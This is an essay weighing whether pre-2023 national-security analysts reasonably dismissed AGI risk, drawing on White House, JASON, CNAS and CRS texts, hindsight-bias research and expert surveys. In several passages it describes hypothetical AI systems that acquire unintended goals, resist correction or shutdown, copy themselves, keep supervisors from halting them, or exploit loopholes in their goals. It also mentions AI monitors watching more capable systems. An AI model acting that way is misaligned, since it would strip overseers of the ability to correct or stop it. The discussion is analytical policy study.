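# Was it reasonable for security analysts to dismiss AGI risk before 2023?

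## The question, and how to judge a past judgment fairly

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do most or all of the intellectual tasks a human can. Nobody had built it before 2023, but for years some philosophers and computer scientists had warned that it might escape human control and do catastrophic harm. Most of the people who advised governments on AI and defence in those years gave the warning little attention. They wrote about drones, image recognition and competition with China, and when they mentioned AGI they usually dismissed it as remote. Language models have since improved very fast, but whether the advisers were negligent depends on what they could have known when they wrote, which is harder to establish than whether later events supported their view.

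The analysts wrote between about 2014 and 2022, and most were American. Some sat on official panels. JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the state of AI research for the Department of Defense in a January 2017 report, which the Federation of American Scientists publicised. Others worked for Congress or on commission from it. The think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS) published a primer for policymakers, *Artificial Intelligence* (2018), with a preface by Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. University scholars made up much of the rest. The political scientist Michael Horowitz assessed how AI would affect the balance of power in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), and said at the start that he meant "advanced, narrow applications in particular".

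Clients often fixed the question in advance. RAND's *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* came from work for a report to Congress, and it assessed how well the department could build or buy, test and sustain AI. An analyst could answer that question fully without forming any view about AGI. Some analysts did consider catastrophe, however. A study for Harvard's Belfer Center, which CNAS (2018) also presented, made "mitigating catastrophic risk" one of three goals for American policy on AI. It drew its lessons from nuclear, aerospace, cyber and biological technology, so the phrase covers much more than AGI.

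### What they set aside

Narrow AI is a system built for one task or domain, such as playing Go or labelling photographs. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019), a briefing for members of Congress, said that most narrow AI uses machine learning, in which a program works out its own procedure from many examples. The briefing defined general AI as "systems capable of human-level intelligence across a broad range of tasks". The JASON panel had used a stricter definition two years earlier. According to ITPro's *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*, a trade-press account, it described AGI research as the attempt to build "machines that can successfully perform any task a human might do".

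A program that wrote competent essays, computer code and legal summaries but could not run a laboratory experiment might count as general under the "broad range" definition but would fail the "any" definition. Two analysts could therefore both write that AGI was far off yet disagree about what would prove them wrong.

AGI risk is the possibility that AGI causes a catastrophe, above all through loss of control. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions and the operators cannot stop or correct them by the usual remedies, such as switching them off, retraining them or cutting their access. Malfunction and misuse are different problems, and the security literature covered both at length. A drone that mistakes a bus for a tank has malfunctioned, but its crew can ground it. A terrorist who uses a chatbot to plan an attack has misused it.

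The argument for taking AGI risk seriously is that someone may build AGI, it may pursue goals its builders did not intend, and people may be unable to correct it. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents an extreme version of this argument. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review for the national-security site Lawfare, lays out the book's reasoning.

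On whether anyone will build such a machine, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that companies say they are trying, that AI may come to speed up AI research, and that no law of physics limits intelligence to brains. Their argument about goals starts from how engineers make a modern language model. Engineers adjust billions of numbers, the model's weights, until its output scores well, and nobody can read those numbers and tell what behaviour they encode. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training for success also produces something that works like wanting, in the sense that a chess engine "wants" to keep its queen. What the system ends up wanting may differ from what its trainers intended, much as evolution favoured bodies that survive and reproduce but produced a species that craves ice cream. On correction, they argue that a machine that thinks much faster than people, copies itself in minutes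 and finds strategies people have not imagined may be very hard to stop.

Kraus thinks each of the later steps is open to serious doubt. Unlike evolution, AI development has engineers who can pause it, run tests and make changes. Intelligence is not the same as power, and cheaper AI systems could watch the more capable ones for signs of malice. Still, the steps need only be possible for the argument to have some force. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst gave AGI a 50% chance this century, a 20% chance of harmful unintended goals if it arrived, and a 20% chance that people would then fail to correct it. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 2%. Doubt about any one step lowers this figure, so sceptics could argue for a smaller risk in several ways. But to bring it to zero, an analyst had to be certain that one step was impossible, and "not yet" or "no sign of it" is far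 from enough to justify that certainty.

None of this reasoning was new in 2025. Kraus places the book in a line that includes Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019), so the reasoning was in print for most of the period in which the analysts wrote. How much evidence supported it then is a separate question.

### Hindsight bias

*Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes the tendency to think, once an outcome is known, that it was easier to foresee than it really was. The paper opens with a physician who missed a tumour on an X-ray that looks clean to the naked eye. Her patient sues, and a second physician, who has seen a later X-ray on which the tumour is obvious, testifies that the first should have spotted it.

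The classic experiments date from 1975, and a medical journal reprinted them as Fischhoff (2003), *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Baruch Fischhoff gave students in Israel a passage of about 150 words on an event they were unlikely to know. One passage described the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkas of Nepal, without saying how it ended. A "Before" group read only this passage and assigned probabilities totaling 100% to four possible endings: British victory, Gurka victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. Four "After" groups read the same passage with a final sentence stating one of the endings as fact. Each After group got a different ending, so three of the four were told something false.

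The Before group put the chance of a British victory at 33.8%, while readers who believed the British had won put it at 57.2%. The Before group gave a Gurka victory 21.3%, and readers who believed the Gurkas had won gave it 38.4%. Fischhoff ran the test six times with four different events, which made 24 comparisons. In all 24, people who thought an ending had happened rated it more likely than the Before group did, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

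Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. The Gurka passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". In one run, students who thought the British had won rated the relevance of this detail at 5.78 on a seven-point scale, while students who thought the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.11. Anyone who rereads a defence report from 2018 risks the same error. A passing sentence about the chance of rapid progress now looks central, though at the time it was one hedge among many.

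Fischhoff then told 80 students the ending and asked them to answer as if they had not heard it. They still rated that ending 9.2 points more likely than people who had never been told it. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere had answered. Those who knew an ending overestimated how likely it had seemed to students who did not, by 8.7 points on average. This last task is close to that of a critic of the old security literature, who must work out what other people could have known at the time.

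Memory is also unreliable. In a related study, Fischhoff and a colleague collected forecasts just before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, and later asked the same people to recall their predictions. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events that happened. So an analyst's or critic's memory of what they thought about AI in 2018 is weak evidence, and a dated document is much better.

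*A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) pooled 95 studies and found a modest average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. Attempts to repeat the 1975 experiments have had mixed results. In FORRT's online atlas of replications, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60, and two failures. One of the failures, the preprint *Hindsight Bias* (Seda and colleagues, 2025), repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between the groups. Pooling all its comparisons gave an effect of only 0.12. The bias probably exists, but its size varies a lot with the setting, so subtracting a fixed ten points from a modern reader's judgment would not reliably correct for it.

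Security analysts' standard case of hindsight bias is Pearl Harbor. Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 study showed how easily people blamed the American commander for missing signals that were hard to pick out from the noise until the attack made clear which ones mattered. Fischhoff credits the study's influence in a later chapter, *Hindsight bias*.

### Good decisions and good results

Hindsight bias distorts estimates of how likely an event was. Outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by its result, can occur even when the odds are fixed and known. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a 55-year-old man with chest pain whose physician chose a bypass operation. Success would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from the operation. Twenty students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable)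 to 3 (clearly correct). The physician had the same information in both versions of the story, but the average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated this with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version of a story, and found effects between 0.77 and 1.1 standard deviations. Outcomes also influenced participants who said that outcomes should not count, with an effect of 0.64. This finding is better supported than those from the 1975 vignettes.

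Baron and Hershey allow results some legitimate uses. If a judge cannot tell what the decision maker knew, a bad result is a clue that the decision maker knew of a danger and ignored it. Results also teach people the odds in similar cases, as drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck teaches a player what is in it. The first use is limited here because the analysts published their reasoning and most of the evidence on AI was public, in surveys, research papers and working programs, so a critic can read what they could have read. Some analysts may have had classified briefings, but those would probably have added little about the general progress of AI research. The second use bears on what analysts should do now. Roese and Vohs make the same distinction, treating hindsight as sound when people apply it to present and future plans, but as a source of error when they use it to grade someone who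 could not have known the result.

AGI risk is also harder to judge because we don't yet know the outcome. No AI system has caused the kind of catastrophe the argument describes, and in December 2025 Kraus still considered it unsettled how hard superhuman AI would be to control and how likely it would be to overpower humanity. Outcome knowledge can therefore bias readers in either direction. They may mark the analysts down because language models have progressed, or up because no catastrophe has happened, without judging what the analysts wrote.

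### What "reasonable" means

The word covers at least three questions.

1. Did the belief fit the evidence? This concerns probabilities, such as how soon AGI might come and how likely it was to escape control.
2. Was the priority sensible, given the probability and the stakes? This concerns attention, money and pages.
3. Did the analysts look at the evidence within their reach? This concerns diligence.

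A person's belief can fit the evidence even when their diligence and advice are poor. In an invented case, a town asks an engineer about the dam above it, where a failure would kill 5,000 people. He looks at it from the road, puts the chance of failure over the next ten years at 1%, and advises the council to do nothing. He never opens the county's inspection file, which happens to support the same figure. His belief fitted the evidence, but his diligence was poor, and he was lucky that his estimate matched the file. His advice was also poor, because a 1% chance of 5,000 deaths is an expected loss of 50 lives, and a proper survey would cost less than resurfacing a street. A second engineer reads the file, arrives at the same 1%, and recommends the survey. Her belief, diligence and advice were all sound, even if the dam bursts the following week, before anyone can act.

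Roese and Vohs describe a legal standard that covers part of this. In many countries a court may judge a defendant only on what he or she could reasonably have known at the time. That includes information the defendant could have found but didn't look for, so a court would not hold the burst dam against the second engineer, and would not excuse the first for leaving the file unopened.

Security analysts had a formula for setting priorities, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) calls familiar in national security: risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. By that formula, an unlikely threat can still deserve work if the consequence is large enough. But a large enough consequence will swamp any probability, and a planner who followed the formula blindly would have to fund a defence against every imaginable disaster. So a fair verdict on priority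 also has to consider what early work could have achieved and what it would have displaced. The same report advises policymakers to ask whether decisive evidence is likely to arrive before a risk is locked in. For most military technologies it does, since a rival's new missile can be seen in tests, but with loss of control, the decisive evidence might be the event itself.

Keeping the questions apart also shows that analysts often treated a claim about current AI as a reason to dismiss future risk. A contributor to the roundtable *Artificial Intelligence and International Security* cites Horowitz and his frequent co-author Paul Scharre, who wrote that the AI systems of the day lacked the "general-purpose reasoning" that people use to switch from one kind of task to another. That claim about the present can be entirely correct without settling what AI will be able to do over the next twenty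 years. To conclude that AGI risk can wait, an analyst also needs a forecast and some view of how long preparation would take.

### Three periods

The evidence changed between 2014 and 2022, so each claim has to be weighed against the evidence of its own period. The first period ends in February 2019, when OpenAI, an American AI company, announced GPT-2, a program trained to predict the next word in a text. The second ends in mid-2020, when OpenAI followed with the much larger GPT-3. The third ends in November 2022, when the release of the chatbot ChatGPT caught the general public's attention.

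Judging a past judgment fairly takes more than resolving to be fair. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), which looks back at the 1975 experiments, Fischhoff concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct past perspectives might help. Roese and Vohs report that considering other explanations for an outcome reduces the bias. For AI, that means asking what else a careful person might have expected at each date. They might have expected progress to stall, as it had in earlier decades, or systems to keep improving one narrow task at a time.

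The cutoff for what an analyst should have known is approximate. Reports take months to write and clear, so an analyst who published a few weeks after a new result can hardly be faulted for leaving it out. JASON's report came out in January 2017, two years before GPT-2, so the later progress of language models can't count against it. The Congressional Research Service's briefing came out in November 2019, nine months after GPT-2, and stated that experts generally expected general AI to be "many decades" away. It is fair to test that claim against GPT-2 and against what experts had told surveyors by then, but not against GPT-3, which came out in 2020.

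## What the analysts wrote

An adviser can dismiss a danger by denying that it is real, by accepting that it may be real but leaving it for a later decade, by telling readers that the text won't cover it, or by never mentioning it. A denial is a claim about the world, so evidence can contradict it. Postponement relies on a forecast and on the assumption that there will still be time to act later. An adviser who calls a danger out of scope is only judging what these particular readers need. An adviser who never mentions it gives critics no claim to check, but a client who never hears of a danger will probably assume that it needs no work.

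Most of the texts mix these forms, and the best-known quotations are often stronger than the pages around them.

### The White House in October 2016

The Obama administration set out its view of AI in the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council's Committee on Technology defined general AI as behaviour "at least as advanced as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks". It saw a "broad chasm" between that and the narrow systems of the day, and judged that decades of attempts to reach general AI by widening narrow systems had made little headway. It endorsed what it described as the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI "will not be achieved for at least decades". MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, reprints the passages on general AI in its web post *White House submissions and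 report on AI safety* (2016).

The committee was firmer in the report's summary, which is reproduced by the Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory. It called machines with broad, human-level intelligence "very unlikely" in the next 20 years, meaning before 2036. Yet the committee also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50% likely by 2040. The two forecasts are hard to reconcile unless nearly all of that probability falls in the last four years. The committee noted that such predictions were highly uncertain, but left this caveat out of the summary.

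The committee fairly described the fear that a sufficiently intelligent machine might design a better one, which might design a better one still, until machines were beyond human understanding or control. It noted that this was an old theme in science fiction and that some industry leaders had recently taken it up. It concluded that the concern should have "little impact on current policy", because the right policies were almost the same whether or not the fear was justified. It said government should work on the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already had, and pay for research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

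If the two sets of policies really are the same, this argument holds even if general AI is ten years away. But they are the same only if work on today's faults also prepares people for a machine that resists correction, which is doubtful. When the administration asked for public comments, Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, replied with four research topics ready for funding. One was how to stop a learning system from acquiring a reason to resist human interference. Better privacy rules or safer driverless cars would not have solved that problem. The committee's advice to fund longer-term research could have covered it, but only if someone had acted on the advice.

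The committee also asked researchers how a government could tell that general AI was getting close, and grouped their answers into three kinds. The first was a single system that handles broader, less structured tasks, such as a robot that cleans a house as well as a person does. The second was a single method that replaces the separate techniques then used for different problems. The third was a solution to a specific technical obstacle, most often transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to another. This postponement therefore came with signs to watch for, along with suggestions for repeated expert surveys and forecasting tournaments.

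President Obama gave a looser version of this argument in an interview with *Wired*. He had told his national security team to worry more about near-term dangers. If general intelligence did begin to appear over the next three or five decades, he said, later generations would be able to "see it coming and figure it out". His case for postponing the problem assumes that the warning will come early enough to act on.

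Some of the public comments went further. Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios belonged "in science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". Tim Day of the US Chamber of Commerce argued that fears of rogue AI rest on the idea that machines can become sentient. This misreads the argument for AGI risk, which doesn't depend on whether machines feel anything. Stephen Smith, writing for the AI researchers' professional association, AAAI, reported that most of his colleagues were sceptical about superintelligence. He still wanted a new discipline of AI safety engineering, but regarded loss of control of AI as no different from loss of control of any other autonomous system. Manuel Beltran of Boeing, one of the Pentagon's largest contractors, warned that AGI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences". MIRI chose these extracts because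 they dealt with long-term AI, so they can't show how common each view was among everyone who replied.

### JASON and the "uninformed" fear

Three months later, JASON's *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) said that the claimed existential threats from AI "seem at best uninformed", in the sentence that critics of the security world quote most. The sentence begins "To most computer scientists", so the panel was reporting other people's opinion, though it plainly agreed. It cited no survey of computer scientists. Instead, it quoted the AI100 Study Panel, a group of prominent AI researchers who had found no cause for concern that AI was an "imminent threat" and were looking only as far as 2030.

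Calling a risk "not imminent" is very different from calling warnings about it "uninformed." JASON had just quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. He gave no date, so a finding about the years to 2030 doesn't answer him. The panel also chose easy opponents by quoting Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, neither of whom was an AI researcher. It had access to the best version of the argument but did not print it. Its briefings, held over three days in June and July 2016, included "Prospects for General Intelligence," a talk by Stuart Russell, a leading computer scientist who takes the risk seriously.

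The panel reasoned that AGI was a small research area with more publicity than results. The main advances of the time came from deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers on large collections of data, and the panel thought that these breakthroughs "may impact AGI only modestly". It saw "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI". This was a defensible description of 2016, because the famous systems of that year each performed one kind of task.

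In the same pages, JASON wrote that certain weapons were "not even a small step" towards AGI, a phrase that is easy to misread as a verdict on deep learning. Its examples were an unmanned jet that could land on an aircraft carrier, an unmanned ship that tracked submarines, and a South Korean sentry robot that asked people for a password and could shoot those who got it wrong. None of these could set its own goals, and the panel was right that they were not a step towards a machine that could.

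The panel was less sure about deep learning. It discussed a photograph of a street scene with an accordion player, and noted that no machine could yet answer whether a passer-by was going to put money in the player's tip bag. It wrote that there was no "clear, bright line" between what vision systems could do and what might need general intelligence, and that a large enough collection of data on human behaviour might one day let deep learning discuss the tip bag plausibly. Elsewhere it explained how to train a network to predict the next word of a sentence, and observed that accuracy improved with larger networks and more data, with computing power as the limit. In 2017 these passages were asides in a technical tour that dealt mostly with images, games and chips, so hindsight may make them look more prophetic than they were.

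One of the panel's formal findings, drawn from the history of games, was that AI successes keep moving the boundary between existing AI and AGI. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion by searching through moves at enormous speed, though people had thought winning would take subtle human strategy. A *New York Times* article soon afterwards predicted that when a computer beat a human champion at Go, artificial intelligence would be getting as good as the real thing. Google's AlphaGo did so in 2016, but JASON found no "breakthrough in general machine cognition" in that win either.

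Two such cases are fair grounds for caution, because both times a special-purpose machine did what people had considered a mark of general intelligence. But someone who reasons this way will discount each success, however impressive. Only a system that did many different things could count as evidence, and such a system was the first sign on the White House committee's list.

JASON's emphasis partly reflects the questions it was given. The Pentagon's research office had written that it needed a science of general machine intelligence because its robots coped badly outside controlled settings, so it presented AGI to the panel as something it wanted. The office asked whether the necessary breakthroughs had happened, and JASON answered, "Generally speaking, no". It advised the department to keep its AGI research modest and put more into AI that assists people. Both were sensible answers to a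 question about where to spend research money.

The office's last question came much closer to loss of control. The office cited a 2015 open letter on AI, signed by many leading researchers, and asked whether people could verify AI systems and build in enough security and control to be sure they do what their users want. JASON replied that this kind of verification was "at present, immature". It explained why in a chapter on the "ilities", meaning reliability, maintainability, accountability and other qualities that engineers expect of a finished product. A trained network contains millions or billions of learned numbers, and nobody can work out from them how it will respond to every possible input.

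The JASON panel's example was a photograph of a panda, which a network identified correctly with 57.7% confidence. Researchers calculated which change to each pixel would push the network hardest towards the answer "gibbon", and added a very faint version of that pattern to the picture. People still saw a panda, but the network now identified it as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. JASON thought such mistakes were probably intolerable in military systems.

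JASON held that fear of an AI catastrophe was uninformed, and also that nobody could yet check what neural networks would do. The two views are compatible if AGI is far away, because an unreliable image classifier can't take over anything. But the case for dismissing the risk then depends on that assumption, and the only evidence JASON had offered for it was the absence of present signs of AGI.

Press coverage was more dismissive than the panel's own report, and some of what people remember as the security establishment's denial came from headline writers. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists summarised the study and added that sentient machines "may be permanently in the realm of fiction". JASON wrote nothing so final. Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity* left out "most computer scientists" and applied the word "uninformed"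 to the public's idea of drones as killer robots.

### Horowitz and Scharre, 2018 to 2019

In May 2018, Horowitz placed AI on a continuum from narrow systems such as AlphaGo to a superintelligent AGI that could think for itself. Between them he put "transformative AI", a term he took from the political scientist Allan Dafoe, for systems that go beyond a single narrow task but fall short of superintelligence. He described Bostrom's worry in one sentence, saying that a superintelligent AGI could "plausibly take over the world" and might even eliminate humans as an accidental result of its programming. He called this an extreme version of AGI but did not call the worry foolish.

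He then gave two reasons for leaving it out of his article. Narrow applications were the most likely to affect militaries "over the next two decades", and experts disagreed, in surveys and elsewhere, over whether AGI that could outpace people would come in the short to medium term or was "still hundreds of years away".

Both reasons suit the article he was writing. His theory explains how new military technology spreads. How an invention changes the balance of power depends on what it costs and how much an organisation must change to use it well. Britain invented the aircraft carrier, but its navy valued battleships and at first used carriers to launch spotter planes, while Japan and the United States turned them into floating airfields. The theory applies only to technology whose uses an analyst can describe, and it assumes that people decide what the technology does. Analysts in 2018 could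 not have described AGI's uses, and people by definition do not decide what a machine outside their control does.

Horowitz cited disagreement among experts only as a reason to leave AGI out of one article, which is reasonable. It would be a poor reason to leave AGI out of a research programme, because if some experts expected AGI in the short to medium term, an analyst who trusts the experts has to give that some probability.

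He returned to the subject a month later with Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger, in the CNAS primer. The two called general AI "hypothetical" and wrote that machines lacked general-purpose reasoning, "at least for now". They recorded evidence on both sides. By December 2017, DeepMind, the company behind AlphaGo, had built one algorithm that could master Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, but it had to train a separate version for each game. In February 2018, it trained a single system on 30 tasks in a simulated world, and learning some of them helped with others.

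In their closing pages, Horowitz and Scharre named progress towards more general systems as a "key variable" in a "highly uncertain" future, and progress on safety as another. They warned that a world in which performance outpaced safety "could be quite hazardous" if nations raced to field unreliable systems, and they urged the government to spend more on AI safety. They were far from denying the risk, but they stopped just short of asking what would happen if general AI advanced quickly and safety did not.

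The primer's safety discussion was mostly about the machines of 2018. An AI system could be brittle, performing well until its surroundings changed and then failing abruptly. It could be unpredictable, as in 2012, when the trading firm Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes because its software made 4 million mistaken trades. Enemies could fool it, as researchers did with a 3D-printed turtle that an AI system classified as a rifle. It could also exploit loopholes in its stated goal, and the primer listed several cases. The primer recommended that human supervisors halt a brittle system when it began to fail. This is good advice for narrow systems, but the primer did not discuss a machine capable enough to keep its supervisors from halting it.

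Robert Work's preface was less sympathetic to the fear. He traced it to films, from *Metropolis* in 1927 to the *Matrix* trilogy and *The Terminator*, and wrote that such outcomes "need to be balanced" by visions of a better future. He did not call the fear false, but a policymaker who read only the preface would have associated it with films.

Scharre (2019) wrote *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* for a workshop that the Stanley Center, an American peace foundation, organised with the United Nations disarmament office and the Stimson Center. He accurately described the AI of the day as "a far cry from the Cylons, Terminators, and C-3POs of science fiction". "Because today's AI systems are narrow", he wrote, human intelligence would remain the most advanced on the planet "for the foreseeable future". This forecast was weaker because it again relied on a fact about current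 systems. Scharre knew that the future was in dispute, but his forecast did not take the debate into account. In a footnote, he mentioned wide-ranging debates among researchers and cited "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which argued that general methods using ever more computing power beat human ingenuity in the long run.

Scharre did write about AI systems that "slip out of human control". He argued that militaries have every reason to prevent this, because such systems would be "not very useful to the military that deploys them". The argument is serious and probably holds for a runaway drone, but other parts of his own work weaken it. He feared that rivals would cut corners on testing to field a weapon first. He also described an experiment in which people followed a robot the wrong way through a smoke-filled building even after hearing that it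 was broken. So a military that strongly wants to keep control can still fail to notice that it has lost it.

Paul Scharre wrote *Four Battlegrounds* before ChatGPT was released, though the book came out three months afterwards, in February 2023. He organised it around a contest between nations for data, computing power, talent and institutions, which is how most security writers thought about AI.

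### Scope notes and silence

Some texts dealt with AGI in a line. In September 2019, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2019), a research centre that works for the Pentagon, presented slides for an internal AI study with the note "We will address: Narrow AI not General AI". *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf et al., 2019), RAND's assessment for Congress, addressed misconceptions about AI as well as the department's readiness. According to the summary in Tarraf (2019), it stressed that recent advances were mainly in supervised learning, where a system learns from examples people have labelled. That was a useful correction for officials who expected too much.

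A few European examples suggest a similar pattern. In the Netherlands, the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies published a study in 2017 called *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Defense*, which covers narrow AI, general AI and superintelligence in about a page of a chapter of definitions. In Britain, Chatham House published a paper on AI and warfare by the engineer Missy Cummings in January 2017. Horowitz quotes her on unmanned tanks and submarines. The agencies developing these were struggling to get them working, so for an analyst who had watched those programmes, the practical problem was that military AI did too little.

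Analysts' silence on AGI is harder to document, but two lists give an idea of it. Pentagon officials briefed JASON on the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to keep America's military lead through new technology. JASON observed that none of the plan's five elements, which included autonomous learning systems, machines that help commanders decide, and networked weapons, depended on AGI. In his preface, Work announced a CNAS task force and named four topics for it: American leadership in AI, the government's own capacity, safe and responsible use, and defence against malicious use. Loss of control was not on the list, though the task force could have discussed it under safe use.

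### Five claims

Five claims recur across these texts.

- A. General AI is at least decades away.
- B. Current methods are no step towards it.
- C. Fear of an existential threat from AI is uninformed, or science fiction.
- D. Narrow applications will matter most to militaries for the next two decades.
- E. The pressing dangers come from brittle, unpredictable or hacked systems.

| Text | Main form of dismissal | Claims |
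|---|---|---|
| National Science and Technology Council, October 2016 | Postponement | A and E, with a mild form of B |
| JASON, January 2017 | Denial | C and E, with a mild form of B |
| Horowitz, May 2018 | Setting aside for scope | D |
| CNAS, June 2018 | Setting aside, with a recommendation to watch | E |
| Scharre, July 2019 | Postponement | E, and A without a date |
| MIT Lincoln Laboratory, September 2019 | Setting aside for scope | None stated |
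| Congressional Research Service, November 2019 | Postponement | A |

None of the main texts states claim B in full. JASON said "not even a small step" about weapons but "only modestly" about deep learning, and the White House committee said that efforts to widen narrow systems had made little headway. "Little progress so far" is much easier to defend than "no step". Only one of the defence texts firmly supports claim C, and it presents the claim as the view of computer scientists. A think tank and a business lobby that wanted to keep regulation light stated claim C more bluntly, as did journalists who retold JASON's findings.

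Claims D and E can both be true while AGI risk is serious. Narrow tools might dominate warfare until 2038, and general systems might escape control in 2040. Brittle classifiers can deserve attention at the same time as research on systems that resist correction. An analyst who made only these two claims therefore said nothing false about AGI, but gave no reason to ignore it. A reason to ignore it required A, B or C, or the White House committee's argument that the policies were the same either way.

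### How typical these texts are

The sample is small and leans towards texts that mention AGI, because a search for the topic finds those first. Texts that don't mention AGI were therefore probably more common than the table suggests. The seven texts are also not fully independent. Horowitz and Scharre wrote three of them between them, and in 2019 Scharre cited the primer they had written together.

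Still, these were prominent documents, including the White House's statement, the briefing that Congress used, and the advice of the scientists whom the Pentagon asked directly about AGI. The field was also small enough that a few authors could account for much of it. Horowitz remarked in 2018 that there had been little systematic academic work on what AI meant for national security.

The most common reason for setting AGI aside, at least in the official texts, was that the people building AI thought it was a long way off. The White House committee cited private-sector experts, JASON cited computer scientists, and the Congressional Research Service cited experts in general. Few security analysts could judge the pace of AI research themselves, so relying on experts' forecasts was reasonable in principle, as long as the analysts understood correctly what those experts believed.

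## What surveys of AI researchers showed

Analysts who relied on experts could consult surveys by several research groups, but the results were scattered. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2019) counted eleven surveys since 2006, only four of which had appeared in academic outlets.

In the oldest polls, many researchers shared the sceptics' doubts. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) describes a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists by the AI researcher Donald Michie. About half of those who answered a question on machines taking over human affairs called the risk negligible, and most of the others called it substantial. In 2006, the organisers of a Dartmouth College conference marking 50 years of AI research asked how soon machines could simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered,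 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". An analyst who formed a view of expert opinion around 2006 had good reason to think AGI was a fringe concern.

### Two polls before JASON's report

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people in four groups: participants in a conference on the philosophy of AI, participants in two conferences on AGI, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field. They got 170 replies, a response rate of 31%.

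The survey defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they thought there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that HLMI existed, assuming nothing badly disrupted science. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. Among the most-cited authors, they were 2024, 2050 and 2070.

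Respondents also estimated the probabilities of five long-run outcomes for humanity, assuming that HLMI would exist one day. On average, they gave 18% to the worst outcome, "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The average was 24% among the AGI conference attendees, 8% among the most-cited authors and 6% among the Greek researchers.

In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017), the computer scientist Toby Walsh objected that only 29 of the 170 were leading experts, and that the AGI group, who might be expected to favour early dates, had the highest response rate. He was right about the response rate, which was 65% for that group. The 29 most-cited authors are therefore the fairest guide to mainstream opinion, although the sample is small. Their median date was 2050. The White House committee's figure of 2040, which presumably came from this survey, is the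 median for all four groups.

The second poll was run on behalf of Oren Etzioni, a sceptic who headed the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In March 2016 AAAI sent it to 193 of its Fellows, senior researchers honoured for long service to the field. AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that studies the future of AI, summarised the poll in *Etzioni 2016 survey*. The only question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty Fellows (41%) replied. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose "never".

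Etzioni reported the results in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016, under a headline about experts not seeing superintelligent AI as a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They noted that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. He had treated 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and counted anyone who expected superintelligence later than that as unworried. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", and he was one of the best-known people warning about the risk. Dafoe and Russell added that more than half of the most-cited authors in the earlier survey had given at least a 15% chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome.

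The poll is good evidence that few eminent researchers expected superintelligence before about 2040, but it is not evidence of how dangerous they thought it would be. Security analysts inferred the danger from the timing when they treated a distant date as a reason for calm.

### The surveys of 2016, 2019 and 2022

Horowitz used a larger survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). In May and June 2016, Grace and colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of the 1,634 researchers (21%) replied. Their test for HLMI was harder than Müller and Bostrom's because it required unaided machines to "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

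Each respondent gave three pairs of years and probabilities. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. On average, respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance within 9 years, by 2025, and 50% within 45 years, by 2061. The researchers instead asked a smaller group when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. On average, that group gave a 10% chance within 20 years and 50% within 122 years.

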